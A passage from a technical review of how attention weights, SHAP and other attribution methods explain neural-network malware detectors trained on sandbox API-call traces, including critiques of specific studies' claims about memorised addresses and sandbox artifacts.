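This could simply mean that several sentences express the same opinion. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one at a time, in order of either attention or gradient, until the decision changed. In every network with a layer that mixes neighbouring words or sentences, the texts where the gradient order changed the decision faster outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In networks without such a layer, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They suggest that a recurrent layer spreads the signal from a few informative words across many positions. Neurlux has a recurrent layer before each of its attention layers, so the same may happen there.

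Later work did not establish attention as a general method of explanation. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) tested LSTM and transformer networks in which most attention weights were forced to zero, but could not identify a core set of important inputs this way. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) used experiments with human participants to test whether attention-based explanations help people understand a model, and concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes the question as less settled, since some researchers think the answer depends on the task and others find attention useful for describing a model's general behaviour.

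Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter, and Serrano and Smith all worked with ordinary text, so their figures may not carry over to malware traces. The diabetes result suggests that attention weights may explain predictions best where a few tokens nearly determine the answer. A memory address that occurs in all the malware traces and almost none of the harmless ones would be such a token. But if the traces also contain a second artifact, removing that token may not change the classifier's prediction.

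### Nebula's layers and heads

Attention is harder to interpret in a transformer, which uses it repeatedly. Each position has a query, a key and a value, three rows of numbers computed from its hidden state. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into Q, K and V, the calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax is the same conversion into positive weights that add up to 1. Every position now has its own set of weights over the other positions. Each such calculation is called a head, and *Nebula* runs eight heads in parallel in each of its two layers. With 32,768 weights per head, one trace of 512 tokens produces 524,288 weights.

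These weights soon become hard to trace back to the input. Suppose that in the first layer, the position of "readfile" takes 90% of its mixture from the address 0x76520000, and in the second layer, another position takes 80% of its mixture from "readfile". A plot of the second layer's weights highlights "readfile", although up to 72% of the mixture (90% of 80%) may have come from the address. Multiplying the weights gives only a rough estimate, because a transformer also adds each position's previous content back in and transforms the result between layers.

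The analyst must also choose whether to average the heads or pick one. If one head gives the address a weight of 0.9 and the other seven each give it 0.01, the average is 0.12. An analyst who picks the most striking head has 16 patterns to choose from and may find one that fits any expectation. *Order in the Court* (2021) describes corrections for some problems with raw weights, including one that accounts for the size of the vectors being mixed. It also reports a more basic objection from other researchers, who ask why anyone should try to make attention faithful when saliency methods already exist.

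In *Nebula*, each position has attention weights only over its own stretch of 64 tokens, and these must add up to 1 even if nothing in the stretch matters. The weights also don't show how much each stretch counts towards the score, because the final layers determine that afterwards.

Trizna and colleagues used both attention and integrated gradients to explain *Nebula*. Their lists of the ten most influential tokens per class come from integrated gradients. The top two tokens for malware were "advapi32" (scaled score 1.00) and "readfile" (0.65), while the third scored only 0.07. For harmless programs, eight of the top ten were hexadecimal numbers, such as 0x406018 and 0x1211f9c. They also trained *Nebula* to distinguish seven types of malware, and 61 of the 70 top tokens for those types were hexadecimal numbers.

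Such a number can reflect real behaviour. The token 0xcf0000 ranked first for three malware types, and Trizna and colleagues found that it occurs only in calls that create a window, where it specifies a window style that many harmless programs also use. Other numbers are harder to justify as evidence of behaviour. Four of the top tokens for detection, three for malware and one for harmless programs, look like memory addresses and lie within 184 bytes of each other. An analyst could probably learn little from such small differences in location.

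Trizna and colleagues report that attention agreed with integrated gradients when they checked by hand. They give no measure of the agreement and print only one example, part of a report on a Trojan called Urelas. In it, both methods highlight "windows", "temp" and "read", which fits a program that works with temporary files. This example is more reassuring than the lists for whole classes, where such words hardly appear. But one fragment cannot show how often the two methods agree, particularly when the researchers could choose among layers and heads.

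### Comparing attention with hand-labelled behaviour

*Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization* (September 2026) replaces this kind of inspection with a numerical measure, and analyses program code instead of traces. The researchers work backwards from each call to a sensitive system function to find the instructions that lead to it. They treat each resulting path as one behaviour, and a transformer combines a program's behaviours to predict its malware family.

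The researchers also examined code from about 50 samples per family by hand, and used what they found to decide which behaviours are malicious. They then measured how many of these appear among the K behaviours that contribute most to the transformer's prediction:

coverage = (labelled malicious behaviours in the top K) / (all labelled malicious behaviours)

If a program has ten malicious behaviours and eight are in the top K, coverage is 0.8. The researchers report coverage for ten samples from nine families. It averages 0.92 and ranges from 0.80 for the Mydoom worm to 1.00 for four samples. Mydoom's top ten behaviours are all file writes or network communication, which fits a worm that copies itself to other computers.

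The agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers also gave the transformer the results of their manual review. They turned the review into a threat score between 0 and 1 for each behaviour, and used these scores in four ways:

- They appended the scores to the numbers that describe the code.
- They enlarged the representation of behaviours with high scores.
- They used the scores as weights when combining all behaviours into one summary of the program.
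- They trained the transformer to predict which behaviours have a score above a threshold.

The third use alone could produce much of the agreement. If three behaviours have threat scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0, their weights in the summary are 0.67, 0.33 and 0, whatever the transformer learns. The last behaviour can affect the prediction only through its influence on the other two. High coverage therefore partly shows that the researchers' scores worked as designed.

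Coverage has other weaknesses. It does not fall when harmless behaviours are also in the top K, and it is always 1 if K is as large as the number of behaviours. Choosing ten of 12 behaviours at random would give an average coverage of 0.83. The study reports neither K for the ten samples nor a random baseline. Its explanations also leave out generic or ambiguous behaviours, where signs of an artifact would be most likely to appear.

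Even without these problems, coverage would measure whether an explanation matches an analyst's view of the program, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. If a network relied on an artifact, a faithful explanation would have low coverage, while a misleading one could score 1.00. A fairer test would be to train the transformer without the threat scores, compare its coverage with that of random rankings, and check whether removing the top behaviours changes the prediction.

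## The finding that models rely on handles and addresses

Qu and colleagues used explanation methods to look for features that an analyst would not have chosen. They trained networks to sort traces into harmless programs and six types of malware, and concluded from SHAP values that the networks often rely on handles and virtual addresses, which differ from one run to the next. This is plausible because sandboxes repeat addresses, and if so, other detectors trained on sandbox reports may well have the same weakness. But a record such as ModuleHandle = 0x76520000 contains both a field name and a field value. Only the value differs between runs, and most of the study's evidence concerns field names.

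### Two sets of traces

The malware traces come from the Avast collection. Bošanský and colleagues recorded them in Prague in July and August 2021 on three physical computers, each running four Windows 7 virtual machines. The programs were older, most dating from 2017 to 2019. Two of the ten families, Emotet and Swisyn, account for 55% of the reports.

Because this collection has no harmless programs, Qu and colleagues took some from popular download sites, checked them with VirusTotal and ran them in CAPE, which produced 44,067 harmless traces. They also ran additional keyloggers (malware that records what the user types), because the Avast collection has few. They report results for the "raw" data without these keyloggers and for the "supplemented" data with them.

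They write that they ran all the files they had collected in "the same CAPEv2 sandbox environment". This very likely means just that the harmless programs and the additional keyloggers shared one installation, though it could mean the installation in Prague. Their sandbox ran on a single computer, they work in Beijing, and they describe producing reports only for harmless programs and keyloggers. The Avast collection supplies reports and file hashes, not copies of the virtual machines. Nearly all the malware traces therefore very probably come from one installation and all the harmless traces from another. Rossow and colleagues had warned against this arrangement, and a similar one gave Gwak and colleagues' forest its perfect score.

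Bošanský and colleagues print an example report that shows how easily the installation could reveal the label. The malware ran from the folder C:\Users\comp\AppData\Local\Temp, so "comp" was the user account on at least one of the Prague machines. One of the two encodings in Qu and colleagues' study removes the symbols from file paths, which leaves "comp" as a separate word. If the harmless programs ran under another user name, this word would be a very strong sign of malware. It is not among the most influential tokens for any class, which is mildly reassuring, but many other details of the installation could also reveal the label.

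Addresses should be much less useful for telling one type of malware from another than for separating malware from harmless programs. If the Prague sandbox assigned programs to its 12 virtual machines without regard to type, a network can't use a library's address to tell a keylogger from a program that steals bank passwords.

Qu and colleagues trained their networks on programs from before May 2019 and tested them on later ones. They randomly discarded samples to keep the proportions of the malware families the same every month, and kept four harmless programs for each malicious one. With 44,067 harmless traces, that ratio allows at most about 11,000 malicious ones. Two families, Adload and Lokibot, appear only in the test data, to test the networks on new malware.

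Splitting the data by date makes the test harder because malware changes over time. However, it does not separate the recording conditions, because the dates are for the malware files, not the recordings. A program from 2017 and one from late 2019 may have run on the same virtual machine in the same week of 2021, so an address that a network memorised from the first could still help it classify the second.

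The family counts are also inconsistent. Qu and colleagues list 4,091 samples of HarHar, which mines cryptocurrency, and 96 of Lokibot, which steals passwords. Bošanský and colleagues list 655 of HarHar and 4,191 of Lokibot, and *BEACON* (2025), another study of the collection, also gives 655 for HarHar. The two labels may have been swapped, because 4,091 is exactly 100 below the original count for Lokibot, and the counts for four other families are also lower by a round number. If the swap is in the data as well as in the printed table, the results for coin miners are mostly results for Lokibot.

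### Scores for the two encodings

The networks received the first 1,024 API calls of each trace, the length that worked best of four between 256 and 2,048. Qu and colleagues encoded the calls in two ways.

The hand-designed encoding turns each call into 132 numbers. Word2Vec, which gives similar numbers to names that occur in similar contexts, converts the call's name into 32 of them. Another 64 describe strings by measuring how closely a file path, library name, registry key or web address resembles 16 common examples of its kind. Feature hashing produces the last 36, with 16 for integers and 20 for addresses. The text-based encoding treats the calls and their arguments as a sequence of words and keeps the 70,000 most common words.

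The table gives accuracy and F1 as percentages, with F1 averaged equally over the seven classes:

| Encoding | Network | Accuracy, raw data | F1, raw data | Accuracy, supplemented data | F1, supplemented data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | Convolutional | 99.04 | 99.02 | 99.13 | 99.13 |
| Hand-designed | LSTM | 98.67 | 98.65 | 98.61 | 98.15 |
| Hand-designed | Transformer | 97.00 | 96.93 | 97.77 | 96.96 |
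| Text-based | Convolutional | 95.15 | 77.46 | 94.80 | 89.69 |
| Text-based | LSTM | 94.09 | 76.15 | 93.13 | 87.39 |
| Text-based | Transformer | 93.77 | 75.45 | 92.46 | 85.76 |

The text-based networks have a much lower F1 on the raw data mainly because of the keyloggers. The convolutional network recognised almost none of them in that data, and a class with an F1 of 0 lowers an average over seven classes by up to 14 points, however few programs it contains. The additional keyloggers raised that network's F1 by 12 points, although its accuracy fell slightly.

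The hand-designed encoding did best in every comparison. Qu and colleagues take this as evidence that expert knowledge still helps, particularly for classes with few samples. The result is clear for this collection, but a score of 99% can't show what the networks learned. The hand-designed encoding may also be better at capturing differences between the two sandboxes.

The networks' mistakes on keyloggers count against the idea that they did little more than recognise the sandbox. When the networks misclassified a keylogger, they tended to label it as a remote access Trojan (RAT), which lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere. The additional keyloggers ran in the same sandbox as the harmless programs, so a network that mainly recognised the sandbox should have confused them with harmless programs instead. Qu and colleagues offer a more natural explanation, that RATs usually record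 keystrokes too.

### Which tokens received the most credit

To explain the text-based networks, Qu and colleagues added up the absolute SHAP values of each token and listed the top ten for each class. These are the tokens that matter most for their conclusion:

| Token | What it is | Classes with the token in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| modulehandle | field name | all six types of malware |
| functionaddress | field name | all six types of malware |
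| baseaddress | field name | banking malware |
| ldrgetprocedureaddress | API call | banking malware, coin miners, password stealers, RATs |
| disableusermodecallbackfilter | name of a registry value | coin miners, password stealers, RATs, Trojans |
| 0x00000000 | number | banking malware, password stealers |
| 0xffffffff | number | banking malware, keyloggers |
| 0xfffffffe | number | coin miners |
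| 0x00006000 | number | Trojans |
| the "unknown" token | replacement for all rare words | password stealers |

They conclude that the networks often rely on handles and virtual addresses, which are hard for people to interpret and unsuitable as stable signs of malware. They warn that this dependence may keep a network from learning broader patterns of malicious behaviour. They propose encoding such values by hand, for instance with feature hashing, instead of leaving them as words. They advise against discarding addresses altogether, because addresses are the most common type of data in the traces and may contain information that analysts overlook.

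The recommendation is reasonable as a precaution, whether or not these networks had memorised any addresses. But the token lists don't give enough support for the conclusion, because "modulehandle" and "functionaddress" are names that occur in every record of a function lookup, on every machine. A network that counted occurrences of "modulehandle" would be measuring how often the program looks up functions, which is behaviour, and the count would be the same if Windows had loaded every library at different addresses. Qu and colleagues interpret a similar name this way elsewhere in the study, treating "keyhandle" as a sign of registry access.

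Seven of the ten tokens listed for banking malware could come from function lookups alone. They are the call "ldrgetprocedureaddress"; three of its fields, "modulehandle", "ordinal" and "functionaddress"; "kernel32" and "dll", which together name a library; and "0", the ordinal when a program looks up a function by name. The list for harmless programs is similar but centres on the registry. Its first three tokens are "hkey", "lpsubkey" and "regopenkeyexw". The first two are also field names, since Microsoft's *RegOpenKeyExA function (winreg.h)* gives hKey and lpSubKey as parameters of the call that opens a registry key. The next four tokens, "local", "machine", "software" and "microsoft", are parts of a very common registry path.

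The four hexadecimal numbers do not look like run-specific values either. The first is zero. The second and third are the 32-bit forms of −1 and −2, which Windows always uses as handles for a program's own process and its current thread. The fourth, 0x00006000 (24,576 in decimal), is more likely to be a size or a set of options than an address, because Windows normally leaves the first 65,536 bytes of a program's memory unused. No list contains anything like 0x76520000.

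This doesn't prove that the networks ignored addresses. Imagine a network that knows the ADVAPI32.dll addresses of all 12 Prague machines and adds 0.6 to the score whenever "modulehandle" comes directly before one of them. The effect needs both tokens, so Shapley values give each of them 0.3. Over 1,200 malware traces, 100 from each machine, the sums are:

| Token | Traces containing it | Credit per trace | Sum |
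|---|---|---|---|
| modulehandle | 1,200 | 0.3 | 360 |
| Each of the 12 addresses | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |

The field name scores 12 times higher than any address, even though this network depends entirely on the addresses. A real trace also has a different address for each library, which would spread the credit further. A ranking of single tokens therefore favours names over values, and would look much the same whether or not the network uses addresses. Adding up the credit of all address values would have been more informative.

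Only the "unknown" token might include run-specific values. It ranks second in the list for password stealers, but it covers rare file names and registry keys as well as rare addresses, so its rank doesn't show which of these mattered.

### What happened without the addresses

Qu and colleagues also used the supplemented data to train networks on six versions of the input: API names alone, arguments alone, names with one of the three kinds of argument (addresses, strings or integers), and everything together. They compared the networks using ROC curves, which plot the share of a class's programs that a network classifies correctly against the share of other programs it wrongly assigns to that class.

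With the text-based encoding, API names alone gave the best results. Adding addresses or integers made the results worse, and adding strings hurt them most. If addresses had been a strong shortcut, adding them should have helped, because the malware in the test set came from the same virtual machines as the malware in the training set. In that situation, even the simple rule "A means malware" can score very well. The result is therefore some evidence against the study's own conclusion.

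This evidence is not decisive, because a network can rely on a feature that lowers its performance. If it memorises addresses that are common in the training traces but rare in later ones, it will do worse than a network that never received them. Input length may also have lowered performance. A function lookup takes up five words instead of one when its two addresses and their field names are included. If the limit for the text-based networks was 1,024 words rather than 1,024 calls, they would have received only about 200 such calls, and the loss of the rest could explain their lower performance.

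With the hand-designed encoding, the full input gave the best results, and Qu and colleagues report that every kind of argument helped. But the address slots also show whether a call has an address and whether that address belongs to the program or the kernel, so a network could benefit from them without memorising where any library was loaded. In both encodings, removing the addresses removed all of this information at once, so we can't tell from the comparison how much an address's value mattered and how much its presence did.

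For the hand-designed encoding, Qu and colleagues report correlations instead of SHAP values. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none. Over all classes, the correlation was 0.51 for addresses, 0.40 for API names, 0.40 for strings and −0.09 for integers. In their table, only strings reach correlations above 0.6 for some classes, although they write that addresses do too. The strongest correlation for addresses is −0.58, for coin miners.

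It is unclear from their description whether they correlated the features with the true classes or with the networks' output. For networks that are right about 99% of the time, the two correlations are nearly the same, and neither explains how a network reaches its decision. Suppose coin miners make fewer calls that involve addresses. A network that received only the names of the calls could recognise coin miners by how rarely those calls appear, and its output would still correlate with the addresses it never received.

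### A registry query that probably comes from Windows

Qu and colleagues also examined a transformer's attention weights on the trace of one Trojan. With the hand-designed encoding, the highest weights were at positions 9 to 13 and 92 to 98. The first range contains a query for a registry value called DisableUserModeCallbackFilter, a request for a loaded library's handle, and a function lookup. They interpret the query as a sign of malware checking for a debugger or a virtual machine, and the other calls as possible preparation for installing system hooks.

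With the text-based encoding, the highest weights were on calls that read the system time or pause the program, and on "keyhandle". Qu and colleagues conclude from this contrast that the hand-designed encoding leads networks to the core characteristics of malware and the text-based one leads them to superficial characteristics. One program is weak evidence for that conclusion, even if attention weights were a reliable explanation. None of the three calls at the first place installs a hook, and harmless programs routinely request library handles and look up functions.

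The registry query has a more ordinary explanation than malware checking for a debugger. Microsoft's *Exceptions that are thrown from an application* describes DisableUserModeCallbackFilter as an error-handling setting. A callback is a function inside a program that Windows calls, for example to process a message. On 64-bit Windows, the system could silently ignore an error in a callback, and the program would carry on in an inconsistent state and crash later for some other reason. A 2009 update allowed Windows to deal with the original error, and this registry value turns the new behaviour on for one program or for all of them. The article does not mention debugger or virtual machine detection.

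Windows has to read such a setting to apply it. DisableUserModeCallbackFilter belongs to a part of the registry called Image File Execution Options, and Microsoft's *image file execution options* (2004) explains that Windows itself looks for certain values there whenever a program starts. It includes a log in which even a program that only prints a greeting triggered queries for nine values. DisableUserModeCallbackFilter is not among them because it did not exist until five years later.

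The API call also fits. Geoff Chappell's *LdrQueryImageFileKeyOption* describes the Windows routine that reads these options. The early version of that routine used NtQueryValueKey, the call that Qu and colleagues highlight. The call comes near the beginning of the trace, where start-up activity would be. None of these descriptions shows directly that Windows reads this particular value every time a program starts, and malware could read it too. Running an empty program in the sandbox would show in a few minutes whether Windows reads the value at start-up.

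If Windows does make the query, it is odd that "disableusermodecallbackfilter" helped the networks at all, because harmless programs should trigger it too. One possible reason is that the two sandboxes differed. The query may appear only with certain Windows versions or updates, or only if the sandbox starts logging early enough. The token is in the top ten for four types of malware, but not for harmless programs or keyloggers, the two classes that Qu and colleagues recorded themselves. This pattern only hints at a sandbox difference, because the token is also missing from the top ten for banking malware, which came from Prague, and it could have ranked eleventh for any of these classes. If the sandboxes did differ in this way, the networks learned an artifact that replacing run-specific values with placeholders would not remove, because it occurs in the same form in every trace from Prague.

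### The missing experiment

The study shows that the hand-designed encoding worked better on these data, and that much of the credit for the text-based networks' predictions went to words from the records of function lookups. It does not show whether the networks also used the addresses in those records, because Qu and colleagues never measured the effect of changing an address. They also assumed that training and test data had the same distribution, so they did not test the networks on traces from another sandbox.

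An intervention test on the networks they had already trained could settle this. They could take the malware traces from the test set and replace each library's addresses with those it had in the sandbox for harmless programs, leaving everything else, including the field names, unchanged. If the networks still recognised the malware, they would be relying on the field names or other parts of the trace. If they began to label it harmless, they would have been relying on the addresses. The test would only require running the networks again, without new recordings or retraining.

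## When explanations point to the wrong features

The fields of a trace often don't vary independently, so it isn't safe to assume, as analysts usually do, that the network relies on a feature with a high attribution and not on one with an attribution near zero. In the record from the Avast data, CryptDeriveKey lies 275,556 bytes above the start of ADVAPI32.dll, so ModuleHandle determines FunctionAddress. A network that recognises the sandbox by its addresses can use either field alone, and there are several ways to divide the attribution between them.

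In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) object that SHAP's result depends on choices the analyst makes beforehand, such as the background data and the rule for filling in missing features, though they accept that its arithmetic is correct. They prove four lemmas about what happens when features depend on each other.

### Two versions of SHAP

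SHAP has two versions, which differ in how they fill in missing features. Interventional SHAP draws their values from any trace in the background data, while conditional SHAP draws them only from traces that share the known values.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with two features that are always equal, and are 0 or 1 equally often. The model outputs x₁ and does not use x₂. When both features are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average output, so there is 0.5 to divide between them.

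Interventional SHAP gives x₁ 0.5 and x₂ 0. Fixing x₂ doesn't change the model's expected output, because x₁ is still drawn from a random example. With conditional SHAP, knowing that x₂ is 1 means that x₁ is also 1, so whichever feature is added first gets the full 0.5. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets 0.25, even though the model never uses x₂.

### How copies dilute the credit

Mohseni and colleagues extend this result to m features that each determine all the others, when the model uses only one of them. Each feature comes first in 1/m of the orders, so conditional SHAP gives every one of them

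φ_j = ( g − E[g] ) / m

where g is the model's output for this file and E[g] is its average output. The feature that the model uses keeps only 1/m of its credit.

In an invented example, a trace scores 0.95, compared with an average of 0.10. The library's address accounts for 0.60 of the difference, and a call to WriteProcessMemory, which occurs independently of the address, accounts for the other 0.25. The network gets the address from ModuleHandle, but the address also appears in the record of the call that loaded the library, and FunctionAddress contains it shifted by a fixed offset.

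| Feature | Used by the network | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModuleHandle | yes | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Address in the loading call | no | 0 | 0.20 |
| FunctionAddress | no | 0 | 0.20 |
| WriteProcessMemory | yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Conditional SHAP ranks WriteProcessMemory first, although the address has more than twice the effect. The problem can be much worse in real traces, because a program that looks up 100 functions in one library repeats the address 100 times. If each occurrence counts as a separate feature, the credit for each falls to 0.006, and a decisive artifact becomes hard to distinguish from hundreds of minor tokens.

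### Credit for features the network ignores

A feature can also receive credit when it only partly predicts another. Suppose that a model uses a feature B and ignores a feature R. According to the third lemma, conditional SHAP gives R

φ_R = ½ ( E[ g(B) | R = r ] − E[ g(B) ] )

This is nonzero whenever knowing R changes the output one would expect.

Suppose a network outputs 1 if a program calls WriteProcessMemory and 0 otherwise, ignoring handles. In this sandbox, 40% of all traces contain the call, but 90% of traces with the handle 0x1a4 do, perhaps because a large malware family always opens the same number of objects before it gets that handle. For a trace with both the call and the handle, a conditional Shapley explanation over these two features gives the handle ½ (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.25. An analyst would wrongly suspect that the network had memorised a handle number.

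The fourth lemma shows that the sign of this credit can reverse if the background data change. The second row below uses the same network and classifies the same trace, but the background traces come from another sandbox, where the handle rarely occurs with the call.

| Method and background data | Share of traces with the handle that contain the call | Credit to the handle | Credit to the call |
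|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, original sandbox | 90% | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Conditional, another sandbox | 10% | −0.15 | 0.75 |
| Interventional, either sandbox | | 0 | 0.60 |

The same mechanism can make a bad detector look good, which is more dangerous. An artifact that predicts malware will usually also predict malicious behaviour. In the earlier example of 2,000 traces, all 1,000 malicious programs and 50 of the harmless ones contain the address A, and the detector checks only for A. Suppose 400 of the malicious programs and 20 of the harmless ones call WriteProcessMemory, and one of those 20 contains A. For a malicious trace with both features, conditional SHAP gives 0.26 to the address and 0.21 to the call. The detector seems to rely on behaviour almost as much as on the address, but it would miss all the malware after the team made a new snapshot.

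### What the experiments tested

Mohseni and colleagues trained two kinds of model, LightGBM and XGBoost, on three collections of Windows programs, EMBER-2018, EMBER-2024 and BODMAS. Both kinds combine many decision trees, and here they used static features such as byte frequencies, text strings and imported functions. The probability that LightGBM scored a random malicious file above a random harmless one was 0.990 on EMBER-2018, 0.964 on EMBER-2024 and 0.996 on BODMAS, and XGBoost did about as well.

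To test dilution, they added exact copies of features to EMBER-2018. With one copy of each of 20 features, the originals' total credit in LightGBM fell from 4.08 to 2.06, a loss of 49.5%. The lemma predicts 50%. They then varied the number of copies from 0 to 100:

| Model | Mean loss of credit | Median loss of credit |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 44.6% | 44.3% |
| XGBoost | 37.9% | 28.9% |

The XGBoost results were erratic. Some groups of features lost over 80% of their credit, while others briefly gained some.

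The close match for LightGBM supports the lemma less than it seems to. Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed, but they explain the results by how the trees choose between originals and copies. A tree can only use a copy that was in its training data, so they apparently retrained the models. If so, the models used some of the copies and SHAP correctly attributed importance to them, whereas the lemma concerns copies that the model does not use.

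This doesn't affect the proof, but it shows a second cause of dilution. A network may itself spread its reliance over several copies of an address. Each copy then has a small effect on the score, so interventional SHAP also gives each one little credit.

For the other three lemmas, Mohseni and colleagues checked only whether groups of features depend on each other. In EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, byte frequencies, strings and entropy (a measure of how random the bytes look) were clearly correlated. Conditional SHAP could therefore credit the wrong features in these data, but the correlations do not show how much credit it misplaces or whether it reverses the sign of any feature's attribution.

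One analysis of EMBER-2024 measured how much more two groups of features reveal about the label together than separately. The largest values, about 0.20 bits, were among groups that describe a file's layout and digital signature. The analysis treats this as a violation of independence, but independent features can also be informative only in combination. For example, two coin tosses are independent, yet you need to see both to know whether they match.

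None of these tests used traces or neural networks. The lemmas hold for any model, but they apply to traces only if the fields depend on each other in the required way. For the same function in the same library file, ModuleHandle and FunctionAddress meet this condition almost exactly. How strongly handle numbers predict behaviour in real sandbox reports is an open question.

### The case for interventional SHAP

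Janzing and colleagues argue that only interventional SHAP answers the question of what a model uses. They distinguish between a feature of the real object and the number that someone feeds into the model. An analyst can change the number for ModuleHandle without moving any library in memory, and the other inputs keep their usual distribution. In the notation of causal inference, where do(...) means setting a value instead of observing it, the expected output Y is then

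E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Lundberg and Lee used interventional SHAP only as an approximation to the conditional version. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is the right quantity to compute, and they warn against changes meant to improve it. Software that uses interventional SHAP, including the usual form of Kernel SHAP, does not credit features the model does not use in the way Mohseni and colleagues describe.

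Their experiments add little to this argument. For linear models with known coefficients, interventional SHAP came closer than conditional SHAP to what they define as the correct credit, which is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. But that is also the formula for the interventional Shapley value of a linear model, so the test favoured interventional SHAP.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that interventional and conditional SHAP suit different purposes. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then changed each applicant's most important features to average values. This reduced the predicted risk much more when the features were chosen by interventional SHAP than by conditional SHAP, which had assigned importance to features the model hardly used.

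Conditional SHAP did better in a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug. The model used only some genes from each correlated group, but conditional SHAP spread the credit over the whole group and so recovered more of the 40. Similarly, it could show that a handle number predicts behaviour in a malware dataset, and that a retrained network might therefore use it even if the current one doesn't.

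### Impossible traces

Interventional SHAP has its own weakness, because it combines values from different traces. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* describes this as splicing and notes that it can produce highly unrealistic inputs. For example, if ADVAPI32.dll is at 0x76520000 in one trace and 0x74A00000 in another, a mixture of the two can place CryptDeriveKey 28 million bytes below the start of the library that contains it.

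Mohseni and colleagues prove in their first lemma that when groups of features depend on each other, such mixtures have a different distribution from real examples. They conclude that interventional SHAP tests the model on files that could not exist. This is right for addresses, but it doesn't follow from the lemma alone, because mixing may only make rare combinations more common.

A network has had no training on impossible traces, so its output for them is largely arbitrary. Suppose that it outputs 1 if both address fields come from the malware sandbox and 0 if both come from the harmless one. Compared with a harmless trace, the two fields have a credit of 1 to divide. The division depends entirely on what the network does with traces that cannot occur:

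| Output if only ModuleHandle is from the malware sandbox | Output if only FunctionAddress is | Credit to ModuleHandle | Credit to FunctionAddress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Researchers still disagree about how serious this problem is. Sarpong and Commey describe researchers in risk management who prefer conditional SHAP because interventional SHAP can give implausibly large credit to highly correlated features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, which uses knowledge of how features cause each other. For a trace, it could take into account that moving a library changes both ModuleHandle and FunctionAddress.

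### Grouping dependent fields

A simpler remedy is to treat dependent fields as one feature. In the table above, the credits always add up to 1, so the total is reliable even though its division among the fields is not. Replacing all the address fields together, with values from a single background trace, also avoids placing a function outside its library. In the earlier example with three address fields, grouping restores the full credit of 0.60 under both versions of SHAP.

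To group features, the analyst has to know which fields belong together and find every copy. Grouping also cannot help when an artifact predicts behaviour, as A predicts WriteProcessMemory, because combining them would hide the difference the analyst is looking for. Interventional SHAP is the better choice in that case.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues suggest rewriting the inputs as independent underlying factors, which would make the two versions of SHAP agree. A trace encoder could store the library's address once and each function's position as a distance from it. CryptDeriveKey would then be 0x43464 wherever Windows loaded the library. This should also help the network, because the distance identifies the function within a given version of the library.

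### Agreement between methods

Different explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six methods on four neural networks. Two of the networks detected Android malware, one detected malicious PDF files and one looked for vulnerabilities in C code. The most important features differed considerably between methods, and for the C code, every method produced a different list of top ten features.

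*Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020) reports similar disagreement among five explanation methods applied to random forests that detected Android malware. The average similarity was below 0.3 on every dataset, on a scale from 0 (no overlap in features) to 1 (identical features). For one malicious app, LIME scored the permission to read text messages as evidence of malware, while SHAP scored it as evidence against. Two of the five methods return short rules instead of scores, which may account for some of the disagreement.

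Later work has not resolved the problem. *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics* (Bhusal, Shin and colleagues, 2022) again found large differences between explanation methods, in malware detection, system log analysis and the detection of manipulated images. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites similar results for LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients outside security. Disagreement alone does not show which method is wrong, or that any of them is. For example, the two versions of SHAP disagree because they measure different things.

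### Stability

An explanation is of little use if running the same method again gives a different one. Warnecke and colleagues explained the same predictions three times and measured what share of the top features stayed the same. They compared the top 50 features for Android bytecode and the top ten for the other networks:

| Method | Android app properties | PDF files | Android bytecode | C code |
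|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.480 | 0.446 | 0.040 | 0.446 |
| SHAP | 0.257 | 0.411 | 0.007 | 0.440 |
| Gradients, integrated gradients, LRP | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The methods in the last row use no random sampling, so they always return the same result. LIME learned from only 500 altered copies of each input, and some of the Android apps contained over 500,000 bytecode instructions.

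Fan and colleagues found much better stability for LIME and SHAP, about 0.85, even though they compared slightly different random forests with 98 to 101 trees. Their apps had only 295 features, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the PDF detector had 135 and its explanations were still unstable. The type of model probably matters too.

Newer studies outside malware found results similar to those of Warnecke and colleagues. In *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), LIME and SHAP had average robustness scores of 17.8 and 13.5 on one dataset, compared with 85.0 for DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) found that LIME tended to be less stable on datasets with longer traces, with a correlation of −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for XGBoost. Sandbox traces are often very long, so analysts should run LIME several times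 before they trust its ranking.

A stable explanation can still be wrong. Fan and colleagues give the example of a program that highlights the edges in a picture, and would give the same result every time without using the classifier. *EGAMA-RC* (2026), which presents a system for analysing computer memory, uses the stability of explanations as one sign that a prediction is reliable, but says that this sign needs validation by tests that change the input.

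### Fidelity

*To believe or not to believe* by Chen, Yagemann and Downing (2019) was an early study of fidelity, or an explanation's faithfulness to the model, in dynamic analysis. They turned traces into images, trained networks to classify the images, and had security experts check LIME's explanations.

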